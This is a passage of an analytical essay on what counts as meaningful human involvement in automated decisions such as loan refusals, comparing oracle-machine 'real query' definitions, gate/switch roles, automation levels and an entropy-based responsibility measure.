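The lender's records have the same problem. Two branches might each refuse 200 applicants on the same day. At the first, a clerk releases the refusals in four batches without reading any of them. At the second, a team of clerks studies all 200 files and finds every refusal justified. Both logs contain 200 lines, each with the system's recommendation, a clerk's name and the word "approved".

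The entry times might reveal the first branch, but they can mislead. The careful clerks may read all day and enter their verdicts together at five o'clock, while the careless clerk can spread the clicks over the afternoon.

The logs match because they record verdicts, and a reviewer who agrees with the system leaves its verdict unchanged. The branches differ in how they would have handled a mistaken refusal. If one applicant had already repaid the debt that led to the refusal, the second branch would probably have granted the loan, while the first would have sent out the refusal with the other 49 in its batch. Unless someone plants such a file, the lender must wait for the system to make a mistake that someone reading the file could catch, and it will then learn of the first branch's failure only if the applicant complains.

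## What counts as a real query

A log of verdicts also doesn't show whether the system would have acted on a different answer. Computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can and cannot work out, has a standard way to describe a program whose result depends on outside answers. Chiodo and colleagues use it to define when a person's answer matters. They wanted a definition that developers could not easily satisfy "in name only". A peer-reviewed version of their work appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference.

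### A program that pauses for an answer

In 1939, Alan Turing described the oracle machine, an ordinary program that can also write down a question at certain points, pause, and receive an answer. The oracle is whatever supplies the answer, and the program has no access to how the oracle reached it. Turing declined to explain what an oracle was, beyond saying what it was not. The University of Washington's *More Powerful Models* quotes his remark that it "cannot be a machine".

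In Chiodo and colleagues' version, the developer writes the program, *T*, and the person is a function, *f*, that turns each question into an answer. The lender's *T* includes the scoring model, the clerk's screen and the rules for what happens after the clerk clicks, while *f* is how the clerk answers. Replacing the clerk changes *f* but not *T*.

Treating the clerk as an oracle doesn't assume that the clerk is wise or even consistent. Chiodo and colleagues allow for a person who gets tired, learns on the job, shares the work with others or flips a coin each morning to choose a moral outlook. The developer can't control any of this, so *T* has to handle whatever answers it gets. Research on AI debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question, also uses oracles. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) the oracle represents human judgement,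 and in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) it may answer the same question differently each time.

### The definition

All the ways the system could handle one application form a tree. Each query splits the tree into one branch per possible answer, and most branches end in an output such as "lend" or "refuse". A query is real if at least two of its answers leave different sets of final outputs possible. In symbols, S(*a*) ≠ S(*b*) for some pair of answers *a* and *b*, where S(*a*) is the set of outputs the system could still produce after answer *a*.

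If the clerk chooses between "lend" and "refuse" and the system carries out the choice, S(lend) contains only "lend" and S(refuse) contains only "refuse", so the query is real. If the system refuses whatever the clerk answers, both sets contain only "refuse", so the query is not real. Chiodo and colleagues call this "all roads lead to Rome".

Under the definition, a person can answer any query with an emergency stop, which halts the system immediately with no output. Stopping does not count as an output, because otherwise any machine with an off switch would meet the definition. A query that offers only "continue" or "stop" is therefore never real.

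Whether a query is real depends on the other queries. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate this with a program that tries to guess a whole number *n*, knowing only that *n* = *m* + *k*. It first asks whether *m* is even, which isn't a real query because either answer leaves every value of *n* possible. It then asks whether *k* is even. This query is real, because *n* is even if *m* and *k* are both even or both odd, and odd otherwise. But if the program had skipped the question about *m*, the question about *k* would not have been real either. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that a query has substance only to the extent that it leads to a real one.

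The example also shows why the sets matter. One version of the paper requires only that the tree fork at the query and that more than one output remain possible afterwards. The question about *m* would pass that looser test, since the tree forks there and *n* could still be anything. But Chiodo and colleagues say it isn't a real query, which makes sense only if one compares the sets.

### Three set-ups

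Chiodo and colleagues use the number of real queries to distinguish three set-ups, and illustrate them with a route planner.

| Set-up | Real queries | Mathematical counterpart | Route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Total function | The driver enters a destination, gets one route, and takes it or ignores it |
| Endpoint action | One, and its answer is the output | Many-one reduction | The driver picks from several routes, such as the fastest or the most fuel-efficient |
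| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly with no limit set in advance | Turing reduction | The driver says "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner asks when, with whom and with what luggage before it suggests a route, a train or another day |

A total function gives an output for every input without outside help. Under trivial monitoring, the program already does this, and the person can only block the output.

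A reduction solves one problem by using answers to another, which an oracle supplies. In a many-one reduction, the program converts its input into a single query and must return the oracle's answer unchanged. In a Turing reduction, the program may make many queries, choose later ones based on earlier answers, and use the answers in any computation.

The halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, shows the difference between Turing and many-one reductions. Suppose an oracle can tell whether a program will run forever. A Turing reduction can solve the halting problem by querying the oracle once and reversing its answer, but a many-one reduction can't, because it must return the oracle's answer unchanged.

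That restriction protects loan applicants. Under endpoint action, a clerk who answers "lend" produces a loan, whereas under involved interaction the program may still decide the outcome after the clerk answers.

Some systems fit none of the three. If a clerk grades how secure an applicant's job is, and the system then combines that grade with a credit score, the system may make one real query, but the clerk's answer isn't the output. Chiodo and colleagues deliberately set aside such intermediate cases, though they probably include many lending systems.

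### Twenty questions or one

The distinction between one query and several is also not firm, because a program can combine several into one. Suppose a program asks a person the same three yes-or-no questions regardless of the answers. It could instead work out the result for each of the eight possible combinations of answers in advance, show the person a table with eight rows, and ask which row applies. It would reach the same results with one query.

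A table covering every combination of answers to 20 such questions would have 2²⁰ rows, or 1,048,576. Chiodo and colleagues call the table completely unmanageable for a person, although it is mathematically equivalent to the 20 questions. A clerk could answer the questions in ten minutes at 30 seconds each, but reading the table at one row a second would take about 12 days.

The equivalence also works in reverse, which allows evasion. Suppose a clerk chooses whether to offer a loan of £5,000 or £10,000, repaid over two or four years. If the screen lists all four combinations, there is one real query, and the set-up is endpoint action. If the screen asks for the amount and then for the term, there are two real queries, and the set-up counts as involved interaction. The clerk makes the same decision either way, so a law that rewarded more queries would reward lenders for splitting up their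 screens.

Chiodo and colleagues are unsure how to classify a fixed list of questions. In their appendix, they call it an involved interaction that doesn't use the full potential of a Turing reduction, but in another version of the paper they say only that it almost looks like one.

### The argument for involved interaction

They nevertheless want regulators to tell companies that taking a decision outside Article 22 requires at least endpoint action, and preferably involved interaction. Their legal argument runs roughly as follows:

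1. The GDPR and the AI Act expect human involvement to protect people's rights and interests.
2. A person can't protect anyone from a calculation that they neither understand nor influence.
3. In trivial monitoring and endpoint action, the person may see only the end product, such as a probability that the applicant will default.
4. Questions during the calculation give the person more influence, bring in their values, reveal intermediate steps and offer more chances to catch a mistake.
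5. A person can't just nod through a series of real queries, since some may need more than a yes or no.

In credit scoring, their examples of such queries are whether an applicant's postcode is relevant and what information should replace a missing credit history. They also argue from computability that, with the person's abilities held fixed, a program that can consult the person repeatedly can solve more problems than one that must relay a single answer.

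The third premise is the weakest. Endpoint action limits the number of real queries but not the information the person sees. A clerk who studies a complete file for ten minutes and then decides is performing an endpoint action, but may understand the applicant better than a clerk who spends the same ten minutes answering 20 questions about fragments of the file. If the problem is that the clerk sees only a score, the lender could show the clerk the file.

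Chiodo and colleagues offer an objection to the fourth premise. They warn that the complexity of involved interaction can hide superficial engagement, because many small interactions may not change the output enough. Fatigue and bias can also build up over a long exchange.

Suppose the lender's system asks the clerk 20 questions, and each answer moves the applicant's score up or down by one point. An applicant who starts at 480 can reach 500 at most, which is below the cut-off of 540, so none of the 20 queries is real for this applicant. An applicant who starts at 530 could reach 550, so the clerk's answers could get them the loan. A lender that classified its system as a whole could point to the second applicant and claim involved interaction for both.

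Stock answers are a bigger problem for the fifth premise than Chiodo and colleagues allow. A clerk who is asked 200 times what should replace a missing credit history can type "rent payments" each time without looking at a file. Chiodo and colleagues concede that a fixed procedure might be able to answer all the queries, but reply that a company would have an incentive to prevent this because it would want to stay outside Article 22. The company has that incentive only if a regulator can tell stock answers from considered ones. Otherwise, it saves money by letting the clerk paste the same answer every time.

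The argument from computability shows what a system could achieve with a person's help, but a developer may use that freedom badly. The argument also has little force when the list of questions is fixed, because a fixed list is equivalent to one large question.

Involved interaction has a further disadvantage for the applicant. The ICO's draft requires that the clerk have a chance to alter the decision, but a clerk may answer every question and never see the resulting refusal. More queries also make a system's behaviour harder to predict and responsibility harder to assign. The law would do better to require a final human decision and treat questions along the way as an optional addition. A real query is still a useful minimum, provided that the definition distinguishes genuine involvement from a sham.

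### The six arrangements

As written, the definition handles most of the lender's arrangements well.

| Test case | Is there a real query? | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk sign-off | No: the clerk can only release or hold | Trivial monitoring |
| Veto window | No: the clerk can only stop a refusal | Trivial monitoring |
| Pointless question | Yes, if a false answer would change the result | Intermediate, because the system goes on calculating |
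| Ignored answer | No: every answer leads to the same result | Trivial monitoring |
| Early filter | Yes for the 800; the system asks nothing about the 200 | Endpoint action for the 800; no person for the 200 |
| Careful agreement | Yes, for all 200 | Endpoint action |

A clerk's careful agreement meets the definition even if the clerk rarely disagrees, because the definition depends on what would have happened if the clerk had answered differently. This is a clear advantage over any test based on the override rate.

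Because of the same feature, all 200 queries still count as real when a clerk with the careful clerk's screen and powers clicks "refuse" 200 times without reading. In the terms of the legal tests, a real query is a condition on power, so rubber-stamping has to be addressed by a separate condition on conduct. Chiodo and colleagues blur this distinction when they class the bank in *SCHUFA* as trivial monitoring, because the bank habitually followed the score but still had the power to answer differently.

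### "What is 1+1?"

The definition clearly misclassifies only one case in the table, the pointless question. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a machine that asks a person "What is 1+1?" Suppose the lender's system asks the clerk this, then lends if the clerk types 2 and refuses otherwise. This counts as a real query under the definition because different answers lead to different outputs. Chiodo and colleagues accept this result and say that such questions may still breach the legal requirement of meaningful input.

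The query passes because the definition covers every answer a person could type, including answers no honest person would give. For example, a clerk who copies an income of £30,000 from an application form as £3,000 may turn a loan into a refusal, even though copying the figure requires no judgement.

The obvious amendment would exclude any query that the machine could answer itself. Chiodo and colleagues' own account of the oracle supports this, since they say the person is there to do what the developer can't automate. Computability theory also supports it, because an oracle gains a program nothing, "except possibly speed", if a program could have answered the oracle's questions, according to the University of Washington notes.

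Taken strictly, though, this amendment excludes everything. A program can answer any finite list of questions by storing a table of the answers, and a lender will receive only a finite number of applications. Some program could therefore reproduce every answer the clerk will ever give, even though nobody knows in advance how to write it.

Under a practical version, a query would count only if the lender's system could not predict the clerk's answer. This would exclude "What is 1+1?", but it would also penalise consistent clerks. If a careful clerk agrees with the system in 98% of cases, the system already predicts 98% of the clerk's answers. As models improve, fewer reviewers would qualify, even though their work hadn't changed. Chiodo and colleagues also recognise that the law or morality may require a person to answer a question even when a machine could.

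A better amendment would count only the answers that an honest and competent person could give after reading the file. "What is 1+1?" has one such answer, and so does a request to copy the applicant's income from the file. Honest and competent clerks could disagree about whether six months in a new job makes that income secure enough, so that question has more than one.

This creates a problem with easy files. If an applicant has no income and three unpaid loans, every honest clerk will refuse, so the careful clerk would have no real query. The solution is to assess the question across all the files the lender uses it for. "Should we lend?" would then count because honest clerks would disagree about some files, while copying an income would never count. But someone has to judge what honest clerks might say and how many debatable files are enough. Without a minimum, a lender could ask a question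 that is open to judgement in one case in a thousand and claim human involvement in all of them.

### Answers that the system ignores

A query whose answer is not used fails the definition, because the system's output is the same whatever the clerk writes. Yet the appendix describes set-ups with "real human queries" whose answers the rest of the computation does not use. This is a contradiction if "real" has its defined meaning. Chiodo and colleagues probably use "real" here to mean that the question is sincere and calls for human judgement, since they contrast these queries with pointless ones.

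The contradiction matters because the looser wording of the definition would allow evasion. Suppose a clerk writes a verdict that the system discards, and a manager then decides whether to lend. The tree forks at the clerk's answer, and both outputs remain possible afterwards because the manager has yet to decide. The clerk's query is therefore real under the looser wording, and a lender could add any number of discarded verdicts to one genuine decision. Comparing the sets prevents this, because the clerk's answer doesn't change which outputs the manager can choose. Any law that borrows the definition should therefore use the comparison of sets.

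The definition should also specify which outputs count. Suppose a lender prints the clerk's reason in the refusal letter, so that one answer produces "refused: income" and another "refused: debts". The outputs differ, so the query counts as real, but the applicant gets no loan either way. A rule for lending could count only the decision to lend, the amount, the interest rate and the term. Legislators would need such a list for every kind of decision, and a company could exploit whatever they left out.

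The definition needs a third precaution for systems that ignore the clerk in only some cases. A system might follow the clerk only when an applicant's score is within five points of the cut-off. The clerk would then have a real query for an applicant on 537 but none for an applicant on 480, despite doing the same work on both files. Regulators can address this by applying the definition to each applicant separately. The lender would have to do the same to determine which applicants were entitled to the safeguards for automated decisions, which is more work than describing its system once.

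### Answers that reverse other answers

A system that does the opposite of what the clerk says passes even the comparison of sets. It always refuses the loan when the clerk says "lend" and always grants it when the clerk says "refuse", so the two sets of outcomes differ and the query counts as real. Chiodo and colleagues call deliberate inversion completely immoral, but their definition of a real query doesn't exclude it.

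An amendment could require monotonicity, meaning that an answer more favourable to the applicant never produces a worse result. *On Positive Computation* (2026) studies "positive" oracle machines, which are monotone as long as their oracle is too. But if the oracle answers "yes" to 0 and "no" to 1, a positive machine can use those reversed answers to solve every problem that ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time (broadly, in a practical amount of time), including problems that aren't monotone. A lender could similarly reverse the question instead of changing its program, for instance by labelling the "refuse" button "approve". The rule would therefore have to refer to what the clerk understood the answer to mean.

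Monotonicity would also rule out some proper uses of an answer. A higher confirmed income might help an applicant get an ordinary loan but disqualify them from a hardship scheme. Some questions, such as whether a loan is for a car or a boiler, have no favourable answer. The requirement therefore suits only the clerk's final verdict, and endpoint action satisfies it automatically because the verdict is the output.

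A subtler reversal makes the definition miss someone whose choice matters. Suppose a clerk chooses form A or form B, then marks it with a tick or a cross. A tick means "lend" on form A and "refuse" on form B. Both results are still possible after the clerk chooses a form, so by the definition that choice isn't a real query. But if the clerk will tick either form, the choice of form settles the result. The question about *m* in Chiodo and colleagues' example has the same structure.

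The flaw also affects ordinary procedures. Suppose the lender grants a loan if at least two of three answers are favourable. Whatever the first answer is, the other two could still produce a loan or a refusal, so the first query never counts as real, even though it decides the result whenever the other two answers conflict.

The simplest repair is to ask whether changing one answer could change the result while the other answers stay fixed. Both the choice of form and the first of the three answers would then count. This test works only if the questions stay the same. In the conversation about visiting a sibling, a different first answer may lead to different later questions, so the later answers can't be held fixed.

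Holding answers fixed also fails if the clerk doesn't know what an answer means. Suppose the system picks form A or form B at random and hides the choice from the clerk. The clerk's tick changes the result every time, but the clerk can't tell in which direction and so can't control the result.

Researchers in computer security encountered a similar problem. In an example in *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), a program shows a user a random bit *x* (0 or 1), takes a bit *y* from the user, and publishes *x* XOR *y*, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The program meets an early definition of secrecy because an outsider who sees only the published bit can't deduce *y*. But the user has seen *x*, so they can choose *y* to produce either output and thus send the outsider a message, as *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* explains of a similar system.

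Wittbold and Johnson's 1990 repair was to compare strategies instead of single inputs. A strategy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation the user might see. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (2014) defines a system as secure if the outsider's set of possible observations is the same whichever strategy the secret user follows.

A regulator can use the same comparison to establish that the clerk does have influence. The clerk has real influence if two of the clerk's strategies lead to different sets of possible results for the applicant. A clerk who can see the form passes this test, because the strategy "tick A, cross B" always produces a loan and the opposite strategy always produces a refusal. A clerk who can't see the form fails it, because the only strategies are to tick or to cross, and either may end in a loan or a refusal.

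The comparison is complex. If a clerk answers three yes-or-no questions, each of which appears in one of two versions, there are 14 situations to plan for and 16,384 possible plans. The comparison also shows only whether the clerk can steer the result, so a regulator would need further analysis to learn which question mattered.

### When stopping is a decision

The rule that stopping doesn't count as an output works for the lender's 200 refusals, because an applicant whose refusal the clerk stops still has no loan. The rule works less well for the 800 applications that the system recommends granting. Suppose each of these loans needs a clerk's release, and the clerk can only release or stop it. A clerk who reads a file and stops the loan has in effect refused the applicant, but under the definition the clerk has done only trivial monitoring.

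The effect of stopping an automated decision depends on what happens if the system produces no output. A stop button can keep an Uber driver's account open by halting a deactivation, but it is useless to a refused borrower, because halting the loan decision still leaves them without money.

The law could deal with this by comparing what happens to the person, not the outputs. Stopping would count if it left the applicant or driver in a different position than the system would have. The clerk would then have real power over the 800 loans, but being able to hold up the 200 refusals still would not count.

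This amendment weakens the protection the stop rule was meant to give. A lender could argue that a manager able to halt the day's payments took part in all 800 loans. To prevent this, the law would have to count only a stop that applies to one person's case. That would exclude the manager but still count the clerk who releases loans one at a time. Even that clerk couldn't lower an unfair interest rate, so the clerk would have real involvement in whether to lend but none in setting the rate.

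Baum and Laux instead ask whether a decision could take effect without the person, and they treat a mandatory sign-off as a necessary part of the process "however routine" it is. On their account, the clerk who releases the 200 refusals in batches is part of the decision, even though the clerk can't turn any of them into a loan.

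## When a person is a necessary part of a decision

People who write about AI often describe a reviewer as "in the loop" or "on the loop", and they use both phrases loosely. Wilson and colleagues trace the image to remotely controlled machinery, where information travels from sensors to an operator and instructions travel back to the motors. A lending decision has no such return path, so it is unclear what being "in" or "on" its loop would mean. Baum and Laux keep the phrases but define them by cause and effect:

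- A person is **in the loop** if the process can't produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. This person is a gate.
- A person is **on the loop** if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override them. This person is a switch.

"By default" describes what happens when nobody outside the process intervenes. The clerk is a gate under bulk sign-off, where the lender's refusals wait until the clerk releases them, and a switch under the veto window, where they go out unless the clerk stops them.

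How a person is classified depends on where one process ends and another begins. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car asks the driver to confirm each lane change but chooses its own route around traffic, so the driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route.

The lender's early filter needs the same treatment. If we take the whole process as one, the clerk is not a gate, because the system refuses 200 people without the clerk. The clerk is not a switch either, because the other 800 applicants get no decision until the clerk acts. The definitions work only if we split the process in two, which makes the clerk a gate for the 800 and leaves the 200 with neither a gate nor a switch. A regulator therefore has to settle which step is the decision before using these definitions.

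### From approval to veto

Engineers have long ranked automated systems by how much authority the machine has. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, reproduce a ten-level scale based on the engineer Sheridan's work. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the machine acts alone and ignores the person. This section concerns the middle levels.

| Level | What the machine does | At the lender |
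|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | Recommends a refusal, and the clerk writes the letter |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | Sends the letter when the clerk clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Sends the letter at five o'clock unless the clerk clicks "stop" |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Sends the letter and lists it in the clerk's daily report |

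Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 changes the person's role from gate to switch, although on the scale it looks like any other small increase in the machine's authority. If the clerk is ill for a day, a level 5 system issues none of that day's 200 refusals, while a level 6 system issues all of them. The step to level 7 arguably matters just as much to an applicant, because the clerk then learns of the refusal too late to stop it.

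A developer can make a required approval unnecessary by changing one setting. Suppose the lender requires the clerk to approve every refusal, but adds a rule that any refusal left unapproved for 24 hours goes out anyway. The clerk's screen, button and job description stay the same, so an inspector would have to ask what the software does when the clerk does nothing to notice the change.

Staff may welcome such a rule. Aviation researchers call the two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. In the survey *Automation management strategies*, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred consent, most often because it gave them control. They moved towards exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. A clerk with 200 files to get through in one working day has little time and a high workload, and so may also move towards exception.

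### Necessary for one result or for all

Baum and Laux also distinguish a person's role in a process from their role in a single outcome. A person acting as a gate is necessary for every decision the process issues, while a person acting as a switch is necessary only for the decisions they change.

Suppose the clerk with the veto window can replace a refusal with a loan, and does so for four of the day's 200 applicants. The clerk is necessary for those four loans but not for the other 196 refusals. Under bulk sign-off, the clerk is necessary for all 200 refusals but improves none of them. Counting the decisions for which a person is necessary would therefore rank bulk sign-off higher, even though it is the worse arrangement.

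The clerk may also have read some of the 196 files and agreed with the refusals. Baum and Laux accept that this reading made no causal difference to those results. They still think it valuable because the clerk would have stopped a faulty refusal, and they consider such watchfulness a large part of effective oversight. But if the law required only that the person be necessary, the lender would get full credit for a careless click in a sign-off queue and none for a file the clerk read with care during a veto window.

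### Before, during and after

A switch can operate at three different times:

- **At the time.** The clerk watches the refusals and can stop or change one before it takes effect.
- **Afterwards.** The clerk reads last week's refusals and has the system adjusted for future applicants.
- **In advance.** A manager sets limits on what the system may do, such as a ban on refusing anyone over a single missed payment, and revises them as results come in.

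Only intervention while an applicant's case is in progress can change the result for that applicant. According to *Automated decision making*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the British regulator's draft also distinguishes intervention during a case from intervention at other times.

Intervention in advance is harder to distinguish from ordinary design. Baum and Laux require that the person set the limits for a particular use of the system and be able to revise them while it is running; a choice that nobody can revisit is only design. The distinction matters little to an applicant, because the regulator doesn't count design work as involvement, and a manager who revises a limit affects later applicants without having considered any of them.

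The length of the delay doesn't decide which category applies. A clerk who checks refusals at six o'clock, before they go out at midnight, is still intervening at the time. Baum and Laux put decisions "released only after batch review" in this category, which makes the reviewer a switch. But they also hold that a compulsory sign-off makes the reviewer a gate, and a batch that can't go out before its review seems to need a sign-off. The two statements are consistent only if the batch goes out when the review period ends, whether or not the reviewer approves it. The lender's bulk sign-off doesn't work that way, so the clerk is a gate.

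### The veto window when nobody looks

Suppose the lender's clerk never opens a file. The 200 refusals still go out, with no action from the clerk under the veto window and after four clicks under bulk sign-off. Either way, the applicants get the same letters and nobody has considered their cases.

The default starts to matter once the clerk stops clicking at all. A gate holds each case until someone approves it, so 200 cases pile up and a manager soon notices. If there is only a switch to stop the system, the refusals go out as usual, and the lender may not learn for weeks that nobody was watching. A gate therefore protects against a reviewer who is absent, but it doesn't help when the reviewer clicks through cases without paying attention.

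Like a stop button, that protection helps a driver facing deactivation, who can keep working in the meantime, more than it helps a refused borrower.

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey rejects any arrangement that gives an operator a short time to veto an attack. He argues that letting an attack go ahead unless someone intervenes undermines the presumptions in humanitarian law that protect civilians. His reasoning suggests a general rule that when the person does nothing, the result should be whatever the law would presume without further evidence.

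Sharkey also rejects systems that select a target and ask a person to approve it, because of automation bias. He cites an experiment by Cummings on the supervision of Tomahawk missiles, in which operators using this kind of control were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. He wants the operator to take an active part in the attack and to have enough time to deliberate about the target.

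The lender could instead grant the loan whenever nobody confirms the refusal within a day. Missing a confirmation would then cost the lender money, so it would make sure that somebody clicked, but it would have no new reason to make sure that anybody read the file.

A regulator learns more from the length of the window. At ten minutes a file, a clerk with one hour can study six of the 200 refusals. Even a diligent clerk has only nominal power to stop the other 194. Suppose the lender instead provides the 33 hours of labour before the refusals go out, and its clerks read every file and can replace any refusal with a loan. Applicants then get the same review as they would if each refusal needed a clerk's careful agreement, although silence still means refusal. Wilson and colleagues similarly treat the default as only one of many features that affect oversight, and would also ask what people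 can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention has any effect.

### Needed, or able to shape the result

The definition based on real queries, which are questions whose answers change the set of possible results, often leads to a different classification. Chiodo and colleagues consider a driver who can only accept or reject a suggested route to be doing trivial monitoring, and therefore on the loop. Baum and Laux would place the same driver in the loop if the car does not move until the driver accepts.

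Chiodo and colleagues ask whether the person's answer shapes the result, and Baum and Laux only whether the person is needed.

| Test case | Is the clerk needed? | Can the clerk's answer shape the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk sign-off | Yes: gate | No |
| Veto window | No: switch | Not if the clerk can only stop a refusal; yes if the clerk can also send it for a fresh decision |
| Pointless question | Yes, if the system waits for the answer | Yes, but only through a false answer |
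| Ignored answer | Yes, if the system waits for the answer | No |
| Early filter | Yes for the 800; no for the 200 | Yes for the 800; no for the 200 |
| Careful agreement | Yes, if refusals wait for the clerk; otherwise the clerk is a switch | Yes |

The clerk can be a necessary step in bulk sign-off, the pointless question, the ignored answer and careful agreement, so testing whether the clerk is necessary does not distinguish real review from a sham. If a law used this test alone, a lender could easily satisfy it by making its software wait for the clerk's verdict and then discard it, as in the ignored answer.

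Baum and Laux describe their categories as a starting point for legal requirements, and don't offer the gate as a test of meaningful involvement. They say that a person in that position also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it effectively. For an applicant, it matters more that the clerk's answer can shape the result than that the clerk is needed, because a clerk who is needed but can't change anything can't correct a mistake. Needing the clerk does prevent the decision from being made without one. A clerk who must choose "lend" or "refuse" before anything happens is both needed and able to shape the result, but may still choose without reading the application.

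### A good switch and a formal gate

Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for a switch who is systematically prepared for the job and in a position to monitor the system and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They leave "substantially" open because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

They then claim that a well-run switch, of the kind required by the AI Act's rule on effective oversight, may protect people better than the formal gate that the GDPR's wording seems to require. This is plausible. Suppose 20 of the day's 200 refusals are wrong. A clerk who signs them off in batches finds none of the errors. An overseer with a veto window uses warning flags to pick 40 files and spends six hours and 40 minutes studying them. If the flags are good, those files might contain 12 of the 20 errors. Even 40 files picked at random would contain about four.

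The comparison is uneven, though, because the switch reads files carefully and the gate doesn't. A team of gates who carefully read all 200 files could find all 20 errors, though this would take five times the labour, and a switch who read nothing would find none. Most of the difference in errors found therefore comes from whether the person reads the files rather than from their causal position.

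Experiments have found weaknesses in both positions. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly eight simulated descents in which the automation needed their consent. Each descent contained a conflict, such as an instruction with incompatible goals. Although the pilots were trained and had good reason to pay attention, they often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. They were most likely to miss conflicts in which the automation did more than they expected.

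To study switches in control, Dekker and Woods gave four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher the rules of a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. In one scenario, an aircraft lost its radio while its altitude was uncertain. The controllers considered taking charge of all the incoming aircraft, then only the nearest ones, then just issuing a warning. They agreed on none of these and left the problem to the pilots. Early intervention was hard to justify, even though waiting would leave little time to fix anything.

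That study was small and exploratory, and the risk from a loan file doesn't grow over an afternoon. But the lender's overseer would still face part of the dilemma, because one odd refusal is weak evidence for halting the whole run, and by the time a pattern is clear, many of the letters have gone out.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence from people's use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to still pay attention, but to intervene while the agent works instead of approving each step beforehand.

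These figures don't show that the experienced users caught more mistakes. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test and that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. A programmer who misses an error usually has to deal with the broken program, whereas a clerk who misses one leaves an applicant without a loan.

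The same person can be responsible for both approving each decision and overseeing the system, and these roles conflict. A clerk who must clear 200 refusals by five o'clock has a reason not to discover that the system is faulty. Baum and Laux suggest having an independent person look for patterns across many decisions, or building software that shows where the clerk's judgements differ from an independent benchmark.

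Their argument is a good reason not to exempt a decision from the law merely because a person must approve it. Under such an exemption, a lender could avoid the law by having an employee click "approve" each time. In practice, European regulators and courts already refuse to count rubber-stamping as human involvement, so the criticism applies more to the GDPR's wording than to its enforcement.

However, a system should not get the same exemption just because it has a good overseer. In the example above, the overseer read 40 files and left 160 unread, so the exemption would remove safeguards from 160 applicants whose cases nobody had considered. Oversight works better as a duty added to those safeguards. Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action an agent takes, which is reasonable for an agent that edits hundreds of lines of its user's code. Refusing someone a loan,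 however, is a single action that seriously affects a person who cannot stop the system.

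## Measuring how much the person changes

A clerk can have power over a system's decisions and still leave every result as the system proposed it. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) set out to measure how much a person contributes to the results. They call this contribution "causal responsibility", meaning a share in producing an outcome, not blame for it, and suggest using it to gauge how meaningful a person's involvement is.

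### The uncertainty that the machine leaves

The measure uses entropy, the gauge of uncertainty with which Sargeant and colleagues flagged doubtful credit predictions. It is 0 for a result that never varies and 1 for a fair coin toss. If *Y* is the machine's output and *Z* is the final outcome, the human share is

H(*Z*|*Y*) / H(*Z*).

The denominator, H(*Z*), is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows only how often each outcome occurs. The numerator, H(*Z*|*Y*), is the uncertainty that remains once that person also knows the machine's output. The share is 0 when the machine's output fully determines the outcome and 1 when it doesn't help predict the outcome at all.

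To calculate the share, someone must know how often each output leads to each outcome, and those frequencies must stay stable. If a clerk reads files in January but only glances at them by June, the frequencies may change, and an average for the half-year would describe neither month. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times if behaviour may be changing.

The share also depends on what counts as the machine's output. In the full version of the formula, *Y* covers everything the machine collected, calculated and recommended. Suppose the lender's clerk lends to every refused applicant with a score from 535 to 539 and to no others. If *Y* included only the recommendations, the clerk would appear to contribute something, because nobody could predict from them which refusals the clerk would overturn. Including the scores makes every decision predictable, so the share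 falls to 0. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses how information theorists should disclose their use of AI, similarly argues that a percentage split between human and machine contributions to research has no stable meaning until someone specifies the quantity measured.

### The clerk's score

Suppose the lender's system recommends 800 loans and 200 refusals. The clerk overturns four of the refusals and changes nothing else. Taking *Y* as the recommendation, the calculation runs as follows:

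1. The 800 recommended loans all go ahead, so they leave no uncertainty.
2. Of the 200 recommended refusals, 2% become loans. The entropy is −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98, or about 0.141. These cases are a fifth of the total, so H(*Z*|*Y*) is 0.2 × 0.141, or about 0.028.
3. Overall, the lender refuses 196 of 1,000 applicants. H(*Z*) is −0.196 log₂ 0.196 − 0.804 log₂ 0.804, or about 0.714.
4. The human share is 0.028 / 0.714, or about 0.04.

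The table gives the same calculation for other clerks.

| What the clerk does | H(*Z*\|*Y*) | H(*Z*) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all 200 refusals and agrees with each | 0 | 0.722 | 0 |
| Approves all 200 without reading | 0 | 0.722 | 0 |
| Reads all 200 and overturns 4 | 0.028 | 0.714 | 0.04 |
| Overturns 4 at random | 0.028 | 0.714 | 0.04 |
| Overturns 20 at random | 0.094 | 0.680 | 0.14 |
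| Tosses a coin for each of the 200 | 0.200 | 0.469 | 0.43 |
| Tosses a coin for all 1,000 applicants | 1 | 1 | 1 |

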